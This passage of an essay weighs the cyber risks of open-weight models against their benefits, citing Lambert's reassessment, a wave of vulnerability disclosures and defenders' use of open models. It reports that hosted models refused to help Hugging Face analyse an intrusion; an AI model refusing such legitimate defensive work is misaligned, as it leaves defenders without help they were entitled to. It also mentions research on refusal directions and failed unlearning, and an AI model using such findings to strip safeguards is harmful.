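None of these tests measures harm to real people or organisations. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that similar abilities would spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

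The release of GLM-5.3's weights later partly tested these warnings. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that the model had reached the level of ability people had feared in Mythos, yet little had visibly changed more than a month after the release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had become public in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. He thought that events could disprove predictions of unprecedented damage from current open-weight models, and that these predictions were likely to be wrong.

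A wave of disclosures, which people named "Black October", then revealed critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including GitLab. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also had a major security incident. On October 30, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it but said that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert.

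He conceded that "fine" was a poor description of the costly period he expected, in which the software industry would have to change how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. But he still saw a large difference between public infrastructure failing and technology companies having to work harder to protect their users.

Lambert supported this with an example from Epoch AI, whose researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The Firefox flaw is serious, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. Finding an exploit is one step in an attack, and the other steps can fail or take human effort.

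The events of October don't settle the dispute, because closed models also find vulnerabilities and a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first. Lambert read reports of overworked response teams as a sign that the system was working. Investigators would need evidence of which software an attacker used before they could attribute an attack to an open-weight model, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider.

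For the same reason, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that these models do little harm. But people would notice the failure of a hospital network or a power grid even if they couldn't tell that a model was used, so the absence of such failures counts against the strongest predictions, at least for the first two months after the release of GLM-5.3. It is much weaker evidence about whether fraud or ordinary intrusions have increased, because an increase could be hard to separate from the existing trend.

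Both sides would also need to say in advance what harm they expect, because "substantial" harm could mean a tenth more ransomware attacks or a week without electricity. Measuring the effect of open weights requires comparing what happens with what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. Researchers might get closer by comparing how often attackers exploit certain kinds of flaws before and after the release of an open-weight model that is good at finding them. Even then, closed models and human skill would be changing over the same period.

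Many people who comment on this risk have something to gain. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails". OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, whose company mainly sells access to closed models, warned in August about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. They may be right, but independent measurements deserve more weight than their claims.

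### Benefits of the same access

Open weights have also helped defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because hosted models had refused to help. Investigators have to examine an attacker's commands and code, and a filter can easily misclassify this as preparing an attack. With an open-weight model, investigators can also keep the details of the intrusion on their own machines.

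Hosted services could meet part of this need by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. But an organisation may not have time to register during an attack, and the provider decides who qualifies. Both defenders and attackers can use a downloaded model immediately.

Safety research depends on the same access. Arditi and colleagues, for example, could not have found the refusal direction through a chat window. Che and colleagues published 64 of their own models so that others could study why unlearning fails. Much of what developers of closed models know about weaknesses such as shallow alignment comes from public experiments on open models. De facto white-box access to closed models could replace some of these experiments, but the developer would choose who gets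 access and which experiments they may run.

Running a model at home hides an attacker's requests as well as it hides someone's questions about an illness, so the privacy benefit is hard to separate from the risk. Most private users don't need a model that never refuses, so a safeguard that survived tampering would affect them little, as long as it didn't block legitimate questions or make the model harder to adapt.
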